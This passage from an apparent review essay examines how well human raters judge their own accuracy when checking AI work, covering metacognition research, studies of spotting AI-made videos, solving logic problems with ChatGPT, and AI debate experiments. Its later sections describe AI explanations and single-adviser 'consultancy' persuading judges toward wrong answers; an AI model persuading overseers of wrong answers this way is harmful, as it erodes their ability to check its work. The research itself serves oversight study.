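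Giving everyone the same items removes this difference, but luck still affects the results, and weaker raters still find the same items harder. Psychologists have long argued over a similar problem, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people with the lowest scores overrate themselves the most. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a study that attributes this pattern to faulty statistics. After correcting the statistics, the researchers found that more able people tended to be the most overconfident. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) argues instead that other researchers have repeatedly shown such statistical explanations to be incomplete. When comparing raters, an overseer can at least keep the same luck from affecting both accuracy and overconfidence by measuring them on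 different halves of the checked items.

Even a careful comparison may not carry over to other work. Klayman and colleagues found stable differences between people in overconfidence. But Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found that people who overestimated their performance on one task did not consistently do so on others. A rater's score from fact-checking might therefore be a poor guide to their confidence in judging code, although the study's tasks (predicting baseball games, solving visual puzzles and guessing people's weights) have less in common than most rating jobs do.

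Asking raters to estimate their total score on a batch doesn't solve the problem, because those estimates also show a hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. A rater who gives roughly the same estimate for every batch will seem too optimistic after a hard batch and too pessimistic after an easy one.

Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) warn in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* that measures of discrimination also depend on difficulty when raters can guess. For example, suppose two raters always know whether they are guessing, and mark 50% when they guess and 100% when they know. The first has 100 easy items, knows 80 and guesses 20, of which 10 turn out right. The second has 100 hard items, knows 20 and guesses 80, of which 40 turn out right. Both have an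 overconfidence score of zero. But lucky guesses make up a ninth of the first rater's right verdicts and two-thirds of the second's, and they get the same confidence as unlucky guesses. The area under the ROC curve is therefore 0.94 for the first rater and 0.67 for the second, although both know which of their verdicts are guesses.

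## Fourth view: single answers and totals draw on different signals

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking, have another explanation for why people's estimates of how many answers they got right fall so far below their confidence in single answers. They think confidence in a single answer comes from the experience of answering, such as how quickly the answer came and how much doubt the person felt, while an estimate of the total comes more from what the person believes about the task and their own ability.

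Gigerenzer and colleagues also gave the two judgments different sources, but they took both to be frequencies learned from experience. In the metacognitive account, a feeling of ease needn't correspond to any frequency, and people can form beliefs about their ability from praise as well as from past scores. This account is closer to Griffin and Tversky's, since strong evidence usually makes people feel sure, but the feeling doesn't always follow the evidence. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, describes an experiment in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one, presumably because they struggled to think of all four.

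He also describes evidence that people leave obvious general knowledge out of their judgments of single items. People learning word pairs predicted how well they would remember each pair, and their predictions were much the same whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year.

### From agreement to confidence

Koriat's model covers questions with two possible answers. A person choosing between them calls to mind a small number of considerations, which may be facts, associations or vague hunches. Each favours one answer, and all count equally. The person picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. Koriat assumes that people use about seven considerations. When he asked people to write down their reasons for and against each answer, they produced only about three, but he thinks many considerations are hard to put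 into words.

He also assumes that people with similar experience draw their considerations from the same pool. Suppose that 70% of the pool for some question favours the right answer, that each person draws seven considerations at random, and that they report the share that agree with their choice as their confidence. Someone with six considerations on one side and one on the other reports 86%, and someone with a split of four to three reports 57%. The chance that exactly k of the seven favour the right answer is

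P(k) = [7! / (k!(7 − k)!)] × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁷⁻ᵏ

The chances that four, five, six or seven considerations favour the right answer add up to 87%, so 87% of people choose it. On average, 74% of their considerations support their choice. For the 13% who choose the wrong answer, the average is 61%, because a sample that goes against the pool usually does so by a narrow margin. Six or more considerations favour the right answer in 33% of samples and the wrong answer in only 0.4%.

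On a misleading question, 70% of the pool favours the wrong answer, and the figures swap places:

| Considerations in the pool | People who are right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% favour the right answer | 87% | 74% | 61% | 73% |
| 70% favour the wrong answer | 13% | 61% | 74% | 73% |

People are equally confident on both questions, and on each the majority is more confident than the minority. Their confidence indicates how many other people would give the same answer, so it is a guide to the truth only when most people are right.

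If a test contained four questions of the first kind for every one of the second, people would get 72% right with a mean confidence of 73%. With equal numbers of each, they would get 50% right and be just as confident. Koriat's model therefore implies, like the first view, that overconfidence depends on the proportion of misleading questions in a test, but it doesn't require people to have learned the validity of any cue.

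### Evidence that confidence follows the majority

Koriat tested the model on answers from 41 people to 105 general-knowledge questions, many of which he had chosen because they were misleading. Mean confidence was 70.9% for people who gave the majority's answer and 64.6% for those who gave the minority's. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, the difference was about 20 points. People were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when the majority was right, but the reverse was true when the majority was wrong.

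He found the same reversal when people guessed the meanings of words in languages they had never heard, and when they compared the lengths of lines. The theory of probabilistic mental models does not easily explain these results, because if confidence is simply the validity of a cue, it is unclear why people who go against the majority should be less sure.

Koriat attributes overconfidence to a difference between reliability and validity. In his account, people's confidence reflects how reliably they would give the same answer, while researchers compare it with how often the answer is correct. On 36 knowledge questions, people's confidence was 12.4 points higher than their accuracy and 6.8 points higher than the share of other people who gave the same answer, but 12.8 points lower than the rate at which they repeated their own answers later. This is weaker support than the difference between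 majority and minority answers, because Koriat had included many misleading questions. Accuracy was therefore bound to be low, and almost any measure of agreement would have been closer to people's confidence.

One of Koriat's findings contradicts the basic model. Across the questions, the majority's confidence rose with the minority's, with a correlation of 0.69. If confidence depended only on agreement, the minority should have felt least sure on the questions where the majority felt surest. Some questions make people confident whichever answer they choose, and Koriat thinks these are the ones that bring a lot to mind. Hoffrage's students, who were surer about German cities than American ones, fit this pattern. A rater who knows a lot about a topic might likewise feel sure of whichever verdict they give.

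If the model is right, an overseer who weights verdicts by confidence will do well on ordinary items but worsen the results on misleading ones, where the majority is wrong and also more confident. A second opinion from a rater with the same background won't help much, because that rater will probably make the same mistake with the same confidence.

Koriat applies his explanation of overconfidence only to single answers. He suggests that totals may come out lower because people don't rely on agreement among considerations when they estimate a total, but he leaves that for others to test.

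### Counting the sure answers

In *The confidence-frequency effect*, Fleisig and Zakay (2014) studied how people estimate a total. They gave 40 students 40 two-choice questions on subjects taught in Israeli high schools, leaving out misleading ones. The students got 70.9% of the questions right. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 76.9%, but they estimated that they had got 57.3% right overall.

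Fleisig and Zakay propose that people count the answers they were sure of, add about half of their guesses and ignore the answers in between. For example, a person might mark 100% on three of ten answers, 70% on three and 50% on four. By this rule, they would estimate five correct answers, the three sure ones plus half of the four guesses, but their mean confidence of 71% implies about seven.

For this to work, people have to remember how often they used each level of confidence. When the researchers asked the students to recall this, their figures were most accurate for 100% and 50%, where the correlations with the true numbers were 0.76 and 0.68. For confidence between 70% and 79% the correlation was only 0.14. The students also explained in writing how they had reached their totals. In 15 explanations they counted all the "100%" answers as right, and in 14 they allowed for guesses, but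 they allowed for answers in between in only two.

The researchers then compared students who had used their confidence in single answers with those who had relied on something else, such as a general sense of their ability:

| Basis of the total | Students | Item confidence | Right | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in single answers | 29 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 52.9% |
| Something else | 11 | 79.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% |

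This result is hard for the metacognitive account to explain. If totals are low because people base them on beliefs about themselves, the students who did so should have had the larger gap. Instead, their totals were almost exactly right on average, while the students who went back to their single answers gave totals that were far too low. Eleven students is a very small sample, and people may tidy up their reasoning when they explain it afterwards. But Fleisig and Zakay report that Griffin and Buehler found a similar pattern with a 20-question test. The gap was largest for people who counted only the answers they were certain of, and smallest for those who went by the difficulty of the test and their own knowledge.

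The counting rule can't be the whole explanation either. In the first Konstanz experiment, all the sure answers plus half of the guesses came to 33% of the questions, but the students' estimates averaged about 53%, so they must have counted many of the answers in between. A looser version of the rule, in which people count too few of the answers they were only partly sure of, would fit both experiments.

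In an experiment described by Fleisig and Zakay, Liberman tested the part played by guesses. She told some people that random answers would be about 50% right, so their estimate should be at least 50%. Their totals were higher than their mean confidence in single answers, while people without this instruction gave totals lower than their mean confidence, as usual. Forgetting lucky guesses therefore seems to be one cause of the gap, but the instruction also set a minimum, which would have raised low totals whatever had caused them.

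### Basketball and other throws

Lucky guesses between two answers can't explain a confidence gap in throwing tasks, where there are no answers to choose from. In *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*, Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011) had people throw rings, ping-pong balls or basketballs and say how well they would do. In all three experiments, people were more confident when they judged throws one by one than when they judged a whole set. The researchers eliminated this gap in the second and third experiments by manipulating the base rate for the specific case. They conclude that people judge a single throw mainly by its characteristics and a set of throws by their own general ability.

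This supports the idea that the two judgments draw on different information. It gives less support to the idea that confidence in single cases comes from feelings during the task, because these people were predicting throws they hadn't yet made. Griffin and Tversky's sportscaster, who also predicts in advance, would show the same gap.

### How single judgments feed into the total

Later experiments show that people do use their confidence in single answers when they judge their overall performance. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, people judged which of two boxes held more dots, switching between two colour-coded versions of the task. They then chose the version they thought they had done better on. In one experiment, 46 people also rated their confidence in judgments for which they received no feedback. They usually chose the version in which they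 had felt more confident. Differences in accuracy and speed did not improve the prediction of their choices once the researchers accounted for confidence.

In *A hierarchy of metacognitive capacities*, Bavard, McWilliams and colleagues (2025) found that confidence in single answers also shaped overall judgments in a memory task, although there accuracy had a separate effect. *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions* reports that people rated their overall performance higher when a series mixed easy and hard decisions, even if they had done no better. The mixture also raised their confidence in the single decisions, enough to explain the whole effect. A rater might therefore give a higher total for a batch of mixed difficulty than for a uniform batch with the same number of errors.

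Overall confidence also influences confidence in single decisions. In *Bidirectional Interactions between Local and Global Confidence*, Van Marcke, Braem and Desender (2025) had 40 people practise two tasks, then told them that they ranked among the best on one and among the worst on the other. People were then tested on both tasks, rating their confidence in each decision and, after every ten, their overall performance. Both ratings were higher on the task with the good feedback, though accuracy and speed were the same. In the researchers' model, overall confidence is a running average of past confidence, and it raises or lowers confidence in the next decision. A person who starts out too confident can therefore stay that way, because each kind of confidence reinforces the other.

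The strict version of the fourth view, in which single answers and totals draw on separate sources, is therefore wrong. The evidence better fits a weaker version in which people estimate a total partly from their confidence in single answers, undercount the doubtful ones, and adjust the total to fit their beliefs about themselves.

In most of these experiments people had to rate each decision, which may have changed their overall estimates. *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* (2020) reports that people can form sensible overall estimates without rating each decision, but leaves open how such ratings affect those estimates. This matters to an overseer who wants both individual ratings and an overall estimate from the same rater.

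### Whether totals lean low

On tasks of moderate difficulty, totals are usually below the truth, as they were for Fleisig and Zakay's students and for the Konstanz students on cities. Otomo and Kawachi (2026) found the same tendency in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*. Their 26 participants looked for a target among six striped patches and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%, either for single trials or for sets of five. They rated sets about five points lower than single trials, and a 50% minimum on single-trial ratings can't be the cause because the scale had no such minimum. A gap this small is expected because totals for very short batches stay close to item confidence.

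These people were also underconfident about single trials, whereas Bavard and colleagues found overconfidence of six or seven points in single decisions. Whether people are overconfident or underconfident about single items varies from task to task.

Otomo and Kawachi also found that confidence predicted accuracy less well after sets than after single trials. After single trials, a one-standard-deviation rise in a person's confidence went with 82% higher odds of being right, compared with 28% after sets of five. Ratings people gave before a set didn't reliably predict how well they would do on it. Longer series may help, because in *Global visual confidence* (2021) people more accurately identified which of two series they had done better on when the series were longer.

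Undercounting doubtful answers is one reason for low totals, and a lack of feedback is another. In the first experiment with the dots, 29 people got 67% right on the hard version and 85% on the easy one, whether or not they had feedback. But when only the hard version came with feedback, they more often chose it as the one they had done better on. People who are never told they are correct seem to give themselves too little credit for answers they felt only fairly sure of.

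People can also overestimate their total scores. This happens when they do badly without noticing it, as they did on the trick problems and on Moore and Healy's difficult tasks. Some people who work with AI also overestimate their scores.

### Reputation and self-image

If people adjust totals to suit their beliefs about themselves, anything that changes those beliefs should change the totals, even when accuracy stays the same. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, tested this with 230 people and then with another 278. They played perception and memory games whose difficulty adjusted to keep everyone at about 71% correct. An "auditor" made only true comments, mostly on right answers in some rounds and mostly on wrong answers in others.

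People rated their overall performance much higher after the first kind of round than after the second, though they had done equally well in both. Their confidence in single answers didn't reliably change in the first experiment and changed only slightly in the second. This is the best evidence that people draw on a separate signal when they judge their totals. By contrast, Van Marcke and colleagues changed both kinds of confidence by telling people how they ranked against others. A ranking may change how people see their ability more than scattered comments do.

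People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave lower overall ratings. According to Katyal and colleagues, this was because feeling sure of an answer raised these people's overall ratings less than it raised other people's. People with more symptoms still responded to the auditor's comments as strongly as others did.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition and self-esteem*, compared 31 people with low self-esteem and 31 with high self-esteem. The groups were equally accurate, but those with low self-esteem rated both their single answers and their overall performance lower. In a further experiment with 72 people, the researchers told some people who got more than half of a set right that they had exceeded expectations, and told others with the same score that they had fallen short. If the ten-point rating scale from "terrible" to "excellent" is read as percentages,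 people underestimated their performance by 4 percentage points after favourable wording, 13 after neutral wording and 25 after unfavourable wording. The unfavourable wording also followed harder practice, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. In this experiment, self-esteem affected confidence in single answers but not the overall ratings.

Differences between people's self-ratings can therefore be a poor guide to who is more accurate. Among about 3,400 people in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024), overall self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy. Men rated themselves higher than women did, and people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression rated themselves lower. The correlation may be so low partly because some people had easier versions of the task than others. Those with easier versions did rate themselves slightly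 higher.

The way a project gives feedback can change raters' estimates of their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. Suppose a rater gets 80 of every 100 verdicts right and usually estimates 75. The overseer starts to spot-check the work and sends a note about every mistake but none about correct verdicts. The rater's estimate might fall to 65 with no change in accuracy. If the overseer uses these estimates to track the error rate, it will seem to have risen from 25% to 35%, although it was 20% throughout. A leaderboard could raise the estimates of the raters at the top, and based on the evidence from Van Marcke and colleagues, it would also raise their confidence in single verdicts.

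## Whether total estimates stay accurate when the work is an AI's

An overseer who estimates an error rate from raters' totals assumes that people can tell how often they are right about an AI's work. Most of the evidence that such totals are accurate comes from students answering general-knowledge questions. Those students could base their estimates on years of marked tests, but few people have ever received a score for checking an AI's work.

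No published study seems to have run the obvious test, which is to ask trained raters of AI outputs for their confidence in each verdict and then for a total estimate. Students in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* caught 54% of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-assisted writing, but the researchers didn't ask how sure the students were about each error or how many they thought they had caught. Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of deepfakes (realistic fake videos), gave their confidence only once for each set of videos.

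Two research groups have asked members of the public both questions. In one project, people judged whether videos were AI-made, and in the other, they solved logic problems with ChatGPT.

### Spotting AI-made videos

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes. Half were real footage and half came from video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants first estimated how many videos they would identify correctly, then rated their confidence from 0% to 100% after judging each one.

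The participants were right 62.5% of the time. On average they had expected to get 61.9% right, and their mean confidence in single judgments was 63.7%. Neither figure differs significantly from their accuracy, and the sample is large enough that the true average errors are unlikely to be larger than three points.

Confidence exceeded the expected total by 1.8 points. Xue and colleagues did not test this difference, but the spreads and correlations they report imply a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference is probably real. It is only about a tenth of the gap in the Konstanz experiments.

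The averages were accurate even though individual participants had little idea how good they were. The same published figures imply a correlation of about 0.13 between a person's score and their expected total, and about 0.12 between their score and their mean confidence. The expected total and mean confidence correlated much more strongly with each other, at about 0.5.

This is also clear when participants are grouped by score:

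| Participants | Right | Expected total | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| Lower-middle | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Upper-middle | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 82% | 64% | 67% |

Xue and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect. But much of it must be due to luck, because 18 videos make a very short test. If everyone had been equally skilled, chance would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual figure was 14, so roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores was due to luck. On a fresh set of videos, the lowest quarter would probably get about 57% right and the highest quarter about 69%. The lowest quarter's estimate was 14 points above their actual score but only about two points above 57%. They made their estimates before seeing any videos, so they could hardly have foreseen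 their bad luck.

Luck doesn't explain all of the mismatch, however. Corrected for luck, the correlation between people's underlying skill and either of their two estimates would still be only about 0.2.

The study is a weaker test of total estimates than its size suggests, because the totals it reports were forecast before the work started. An overseer would want a rater's total to reflect how the work went, which a forecast can't do. Xue and colleagues asked participants again after the last video how many they had got right, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports the answers.

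The confidence scale is a bigger problem. With two possible answers, a figure below 50% makes little sense. The Konstanz students given the full scale were told what such a figure meant, and they hardly ever gave one. Participants here were asked only how confident they were in their judgment. Their ratings had a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 24 points, so many must have been below 50%, and one participant's ratings averaged 1%. People who gave such low ratings presumably used 0% to mean "no idea".

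If all participants had treated 0% as a pure guess and 100% as certainty, a mean confidence of 64% would correspond to an 82% chance of being right. Confidence would then be about 20 points above both the expected total and the accuracy, much as in the older experiments on hard questions. Participants probably read the scale differently, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

The choice of videos also matters. Xue and colleagues discarded AI-made videos that looked obviously artificial, then tested 58 videos on 100 other people and dropped the unsuitable ones. A person might expect to get about 62% right on any unfamiliar task with two answers, a little better than guessing. That expectation was accurate for these videos, but it would have been too low with cruder fakes.

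Even within the study, confidence fell much less than accuracy on the harder videos. People judged 66% of the entertainment videos correctly and 58% of the environmental ones, but their mean confidence fell only from 64% to 62%. They were most overconfident, by about nine points, on AI-made environmental scenes. Each person gave one total estimate for all 18 videos, so we can't tell whether a separate total for each subject would have been more accurate.

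Deciding who made a video also differs from most rating work. A rater checking an answer can look for a specific mistake and sometimes prove it, but these participants often had only an impression of whether a scene looked real.

### Solving problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate their total score after the work, as an overseer would. In the first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Beside each problem was a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", scored from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had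 solved correctly.

They solved an average of 12.98 problems and estimated that they had solved 16.50. Their confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, or about 81 overall. Their estimated score and average confidence were both above 80%, while their accuracy was 65%.

The participants might not have tried hard to judge themselves. In a second study, the researchers promised a bonus for an estimate close to the true score, and analysed 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked without it. The 50 pence bonus did not make the estimates accurate, but it may have been too small. Payment did help in a related experiment mentioned in *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), where people stopped overrating their ability to recognise AI-written text once they could earn money by judging that ability accurately.

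The next table compares the two ChatGPT studies with the one on videos. Fernandes and colleagues report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so the averages here weight each figure by how common that kind of answer was.

| Task | Right | Item confidence | Total estimate | Confidence minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos (Xue and colleagues) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.9%, given beforehand | 2 points |
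| Logic with ChatGPT, first study (Fernandes and colleagues) | 64.9% | 80.6% | 82.5% | −2 points |
| Logic with ChatGPT, second study | 66.6% | 84.8% | 85.7% | −1 point |
| Logic without ChatGPT, second study | 48.6% | 75.2% | 68.1% | 7 points |

People who worked alone show a smaller gap than usual, with confidence seven points above their total estimate. Among those who used ChatGPT, the two figures are almost identical, and both are nearly 20 points too high.

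An overseer could easily take this agreement as evidence that both estimates are right. Suppose raters judged 1,000 AI answers with the same accuracy and self-assessments as the ChatGPT users in the second study. Their mean confidence would suggest about 150 wrong verdicts and their total estimates about 145, but the real number would be about 335.

A slider from "unsure" to "certain" doesn't measure probability, so the size of each gap in the table is uncertain. But both groups in the second study used the same slider, so its wording can't easily explain why only one had a gap. The roughly eight-point difference between the groups is also too large to attribute to chance.

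Each group began with 250 people, but the researchers excluded 43 from the group without ChatGPT and only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If hasty people judge themselves differently, this imbalance could have affected the comparison.

### What ChatGPT changed

People who used ChatGPT solved 3.6 more problems out of 20 than those who worked alone, and their estimates were 3.5 higher. Both groups overestimated their score by just under four problems, so ChatGPT did not make total estimates less accurate in this study. It closed the gap between total estimates and item confidence because the estimates rose by about 18 percentage points while item confidence rose by only ten.

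ChatGPT looked more harmful in the first study, where Fernandes and colleagues found about twice as much bias among its users as among 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in earlier research. The second study is the better comparison because both groups did the same task for the same researchers and were offered the same bonus.

The results for people who worked alone also give a reason to doubt that total estimates are generally accurate. These people got about half of the problems right, as the Konstanz students did on the selected questions. The students' total estimates were close to the truth on average, but these people's estimates were almost 20 points too high. Each problem here had several possible answers, so, unlike the students, they would not expect to get about half right by guessing.

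ChatGPT did little to help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.62 with it and 0.61 without. In the second study, ChatGPT users were only about three points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so reviewing their least confident answers first would have found mistakes only slightly faster than reviewing answers at random.

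These people were answering questions rather than grading answers, but for many of them the difference was small. Fernandes and colleagues classified 145 of the 246 people in the first study as relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting its answer. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article about the research, most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The researchers counted 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, so some people must have sent many more.

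Someone who accepts every ChatGPT answer is like a rater who marks every answer "correct". Their accuracy is ChatGPT's accuracy, and their estimate of their total score is a group estimate of how often ChatGPT solves such problems. A rater who rejects some answers must also judge how good they are at catching mistakes, which neither study measured. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers over 100 runs, slightly more than participants averaged with its help.

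The size of the error also depends on the model. Newer models would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so if people still estimated 17 out of 20, their totals would be too low.

### Totals without a record

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that people estimate a total from their past scores on similar tests. Someone whose work with ChatGPT has never been marked has no such scores, and the most obvious substitute is their opinion of ChatGPT.

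After the first study, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own, about four more than it did, and that they would have solved 11.6 without it. They estimated their own score with its help at 16.5, much closer to their estimate for ChatGPT alone than to their estimate for themselves alone. Before starting, they had expected to score 16.0, so working through all 20 problems changed their estimate by only half a problem.

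People who think ChatGPT is right about 85% of the time may feel about 85% sure of each answer they take from it and expect about 85% of those answers to be right. Their confidence in each answer and their estimate of the total would then come from the same belief, so any error in that belief would affect both equally. A high opinion of AI may be common. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people think an AI is more confident than a human even when the two are equally accurate.

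The lack of a record may explain why the gap disappeared, but it doesn't explain why the totals were so high. The people who worked alone had taken many marked tests, and they overestimated their scores just as much. They may have been thinking of ordinary school tests, which are easier than a law school entrance exam and for which an estimate of 68% would be reasonable. Gigerenzer and colleagues could say that these people used the wrong reference class, though this is an explanation after the fact. Their stronger claim, that confidence in single answers will exceed the estimated total even when people have learned the wrong cue validities, fails for the people who used ChatGPT.

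Griffin and Tversky's account fits the high confidence in ChatGPT's wrong answers. ChatGPT can argue for a wrong answer as clearly and methodically as for a right one, so its argument makes a strong impression but deserves little weight. Griffin and Tversky's sportscaster thinks of past results and so becomes more cautious about a whole season, but someone who hasn't seen ChatGPT's past results can't do that.

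The students who planned projects in Griffin and Buehler's studies also lacked a good record of their successes, yet those who answered both questions were more cautious in their frequency estimates. The people who worked without ChatGPT were also more cautious in theirs, but the ChatGPT users weren't.

Luck and regression toward the mean account for much of the pattern in the video study, but they can't shift the average of 245 people by almost four problems. In the first ChatGPT study, even the 22 top scorers, who all got 16 right, estimated 17.7 on average, whereas the top scorers in the video study underestimated themselves.

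Difficulty seems to affect item confidence. The overconfidence score was about 27 points without ChatGPT and 18 with it, as expected when a task becomes easier. Total estimates were 19 or 20 points too high in both groups, although the easier task should have made them more accurate too, since Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their performance mainly on hard tasks. ChatGPT may therefore have made people's total estimates more optimistic than they would otherwise have been for a task of this difficulty.

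The metacognitive account may also explain the missing gap. If totals usually come out low because people undercount doubtful answers, ChatGPT may close the gap by leaving people fairly sure of almost every answer. In the second study, ChatGPT users had a mean confidence of 83 even on wrong answers, which fits this explanation. Their totals also had a correlation of 0.62 with their confidence. Fernandes and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether people with more doubtful answers gave totals further below their confidence.

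The video study offers some evidence that people's beliefs about themselves affect their estimated totals more than their item confidence. Participants rated their own AI literacy, including how well they could tell whether they were dealing with an AI or a person. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an expected total about 11 points higher relative to accuracy, but with item confidence only about five points higher. Participants rated their literacy and estimated their total before they saw any videos, which may have strengthened the link between the two.

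In both ChatGPT studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2. Raters chosen for their self-reported knowledge of AI may therefore need a larger correction to their total estimates.

Participants in the video study had probably never had their ability to spot AI-made videos measured either, and the gap between their two figures was also small. This fits the idea that people fall back on one general belief when they have no record, though the ambiguous scale could also explain it. Their average belief happened to be right for those 18 videos, while the ChatGPT users' belief was wrong for those 20 problems. Without a record, neither group could tell whether its belief was right.

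Feedback can supply such a record. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found that people who didn't see their results until the end made the most mistakes when they felt surest. This problem largely disappeared among people who got feedback after every answer. The study did not ask for total estimates. Trained raters whose projects regularly tell them their scores would have past results to weigh against the impression each answer makes, so they might give better total estimates than the people in these studies, and might also show the usual gap again.

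## How sure people are when they check one AI answer

In the studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT were too sure of their answers by nearly 20 points. But they were solving the problems themselves, whereas a rater judges an answer an AI has already given. Several studies have put people in the rater's position and measured their accuracy or confidence on single answers, without asking for a total estimate.

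Checking an AI's answer differs from taking a quiz in ways that could affect people's confidence. The AI usually explains its answer, and the explanation may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. The AI may rarely make errors, and it may state how confident it is. There is good experimental evidence that explanations and statements of confidence change how sure people are. We can work out in theory what effect rare errors should have, but none of these experiments varied how often the AI was right while keeping everything else the same.

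### Estimating whether the AI is right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are long out of date, so their accuracy figures don't describe current models.

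A probability that the AI is right differs slightly from item confidence, which concerns the rater's own verdict.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into ranges and found the gap between the mean estimate and the proportion of correct answers in each range. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of these gaps, with more weight given to ranges with more estimates. The researchers calculated it for the participants and for the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. The participants didn't see this probability.

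| Answers judged | AI right | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model | Area under ROC curve, people | Area under ROC curve, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 26.4 points | 10.4 points | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 29.1 points | 15.4 points | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 16.5 points | 14.1 points | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence distinguished them much better, so the explanations did not convey information that the models had.

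The calibration error doesn't show whether people were too sure or not sure enough. Steyvers and colleagues also published a figure that counts only the ranges where estimates were too high, and multiplies each excess by the mean estimate in that range. This figure can't be larger than the true excess, so the two measures together limit what the overconfidence score could be. The score was between 18 and 26 points for GPT-3.5, between 17 and 29 for PaLM 2, and between 0 and 17 for the trivia.

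Gigerenzer and colleagues would ask how the questions were chosen. The experiment used roughly equal numbers from each level of the model's internal confidence, which brought in many that the model tended to get wrong. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. If participants expected its usual accuracy, this 22-point drop could explain all of their overconfidence about trivia. It can't explain their overconfidence about PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full set of exam questions and 50% of the selected ones. A defender of Gigerenzer's theory could still say that people were used to asking AI easier questions than these.

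The participants also had little knowledge of their own to check the answers against. After judging each exam answer, they gave their own answer, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When the two answers differed, the participant was right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the AI's answers in it.

### Explanations that persuade

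In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure". Each question appeared about equally often in each form, so differences between the questions can't account for the results.

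People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts this if a long explanation makes the case for an answer look stronger without making it more reliable.

Experiments on AI debate offer another test. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned to it. The assigned answer is correct only half the time, so any confidence the AI creates in it is unjustified.

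In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

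The judges were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they rated their confidence above 80. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. These scores are approximate because some judges may have used 0 to mean a pure guess, as people in the video study seem to have done. But using the scale that way can't explain the overconfidence at the top, because a rating of 80 would then mean a 90% chance of being right.

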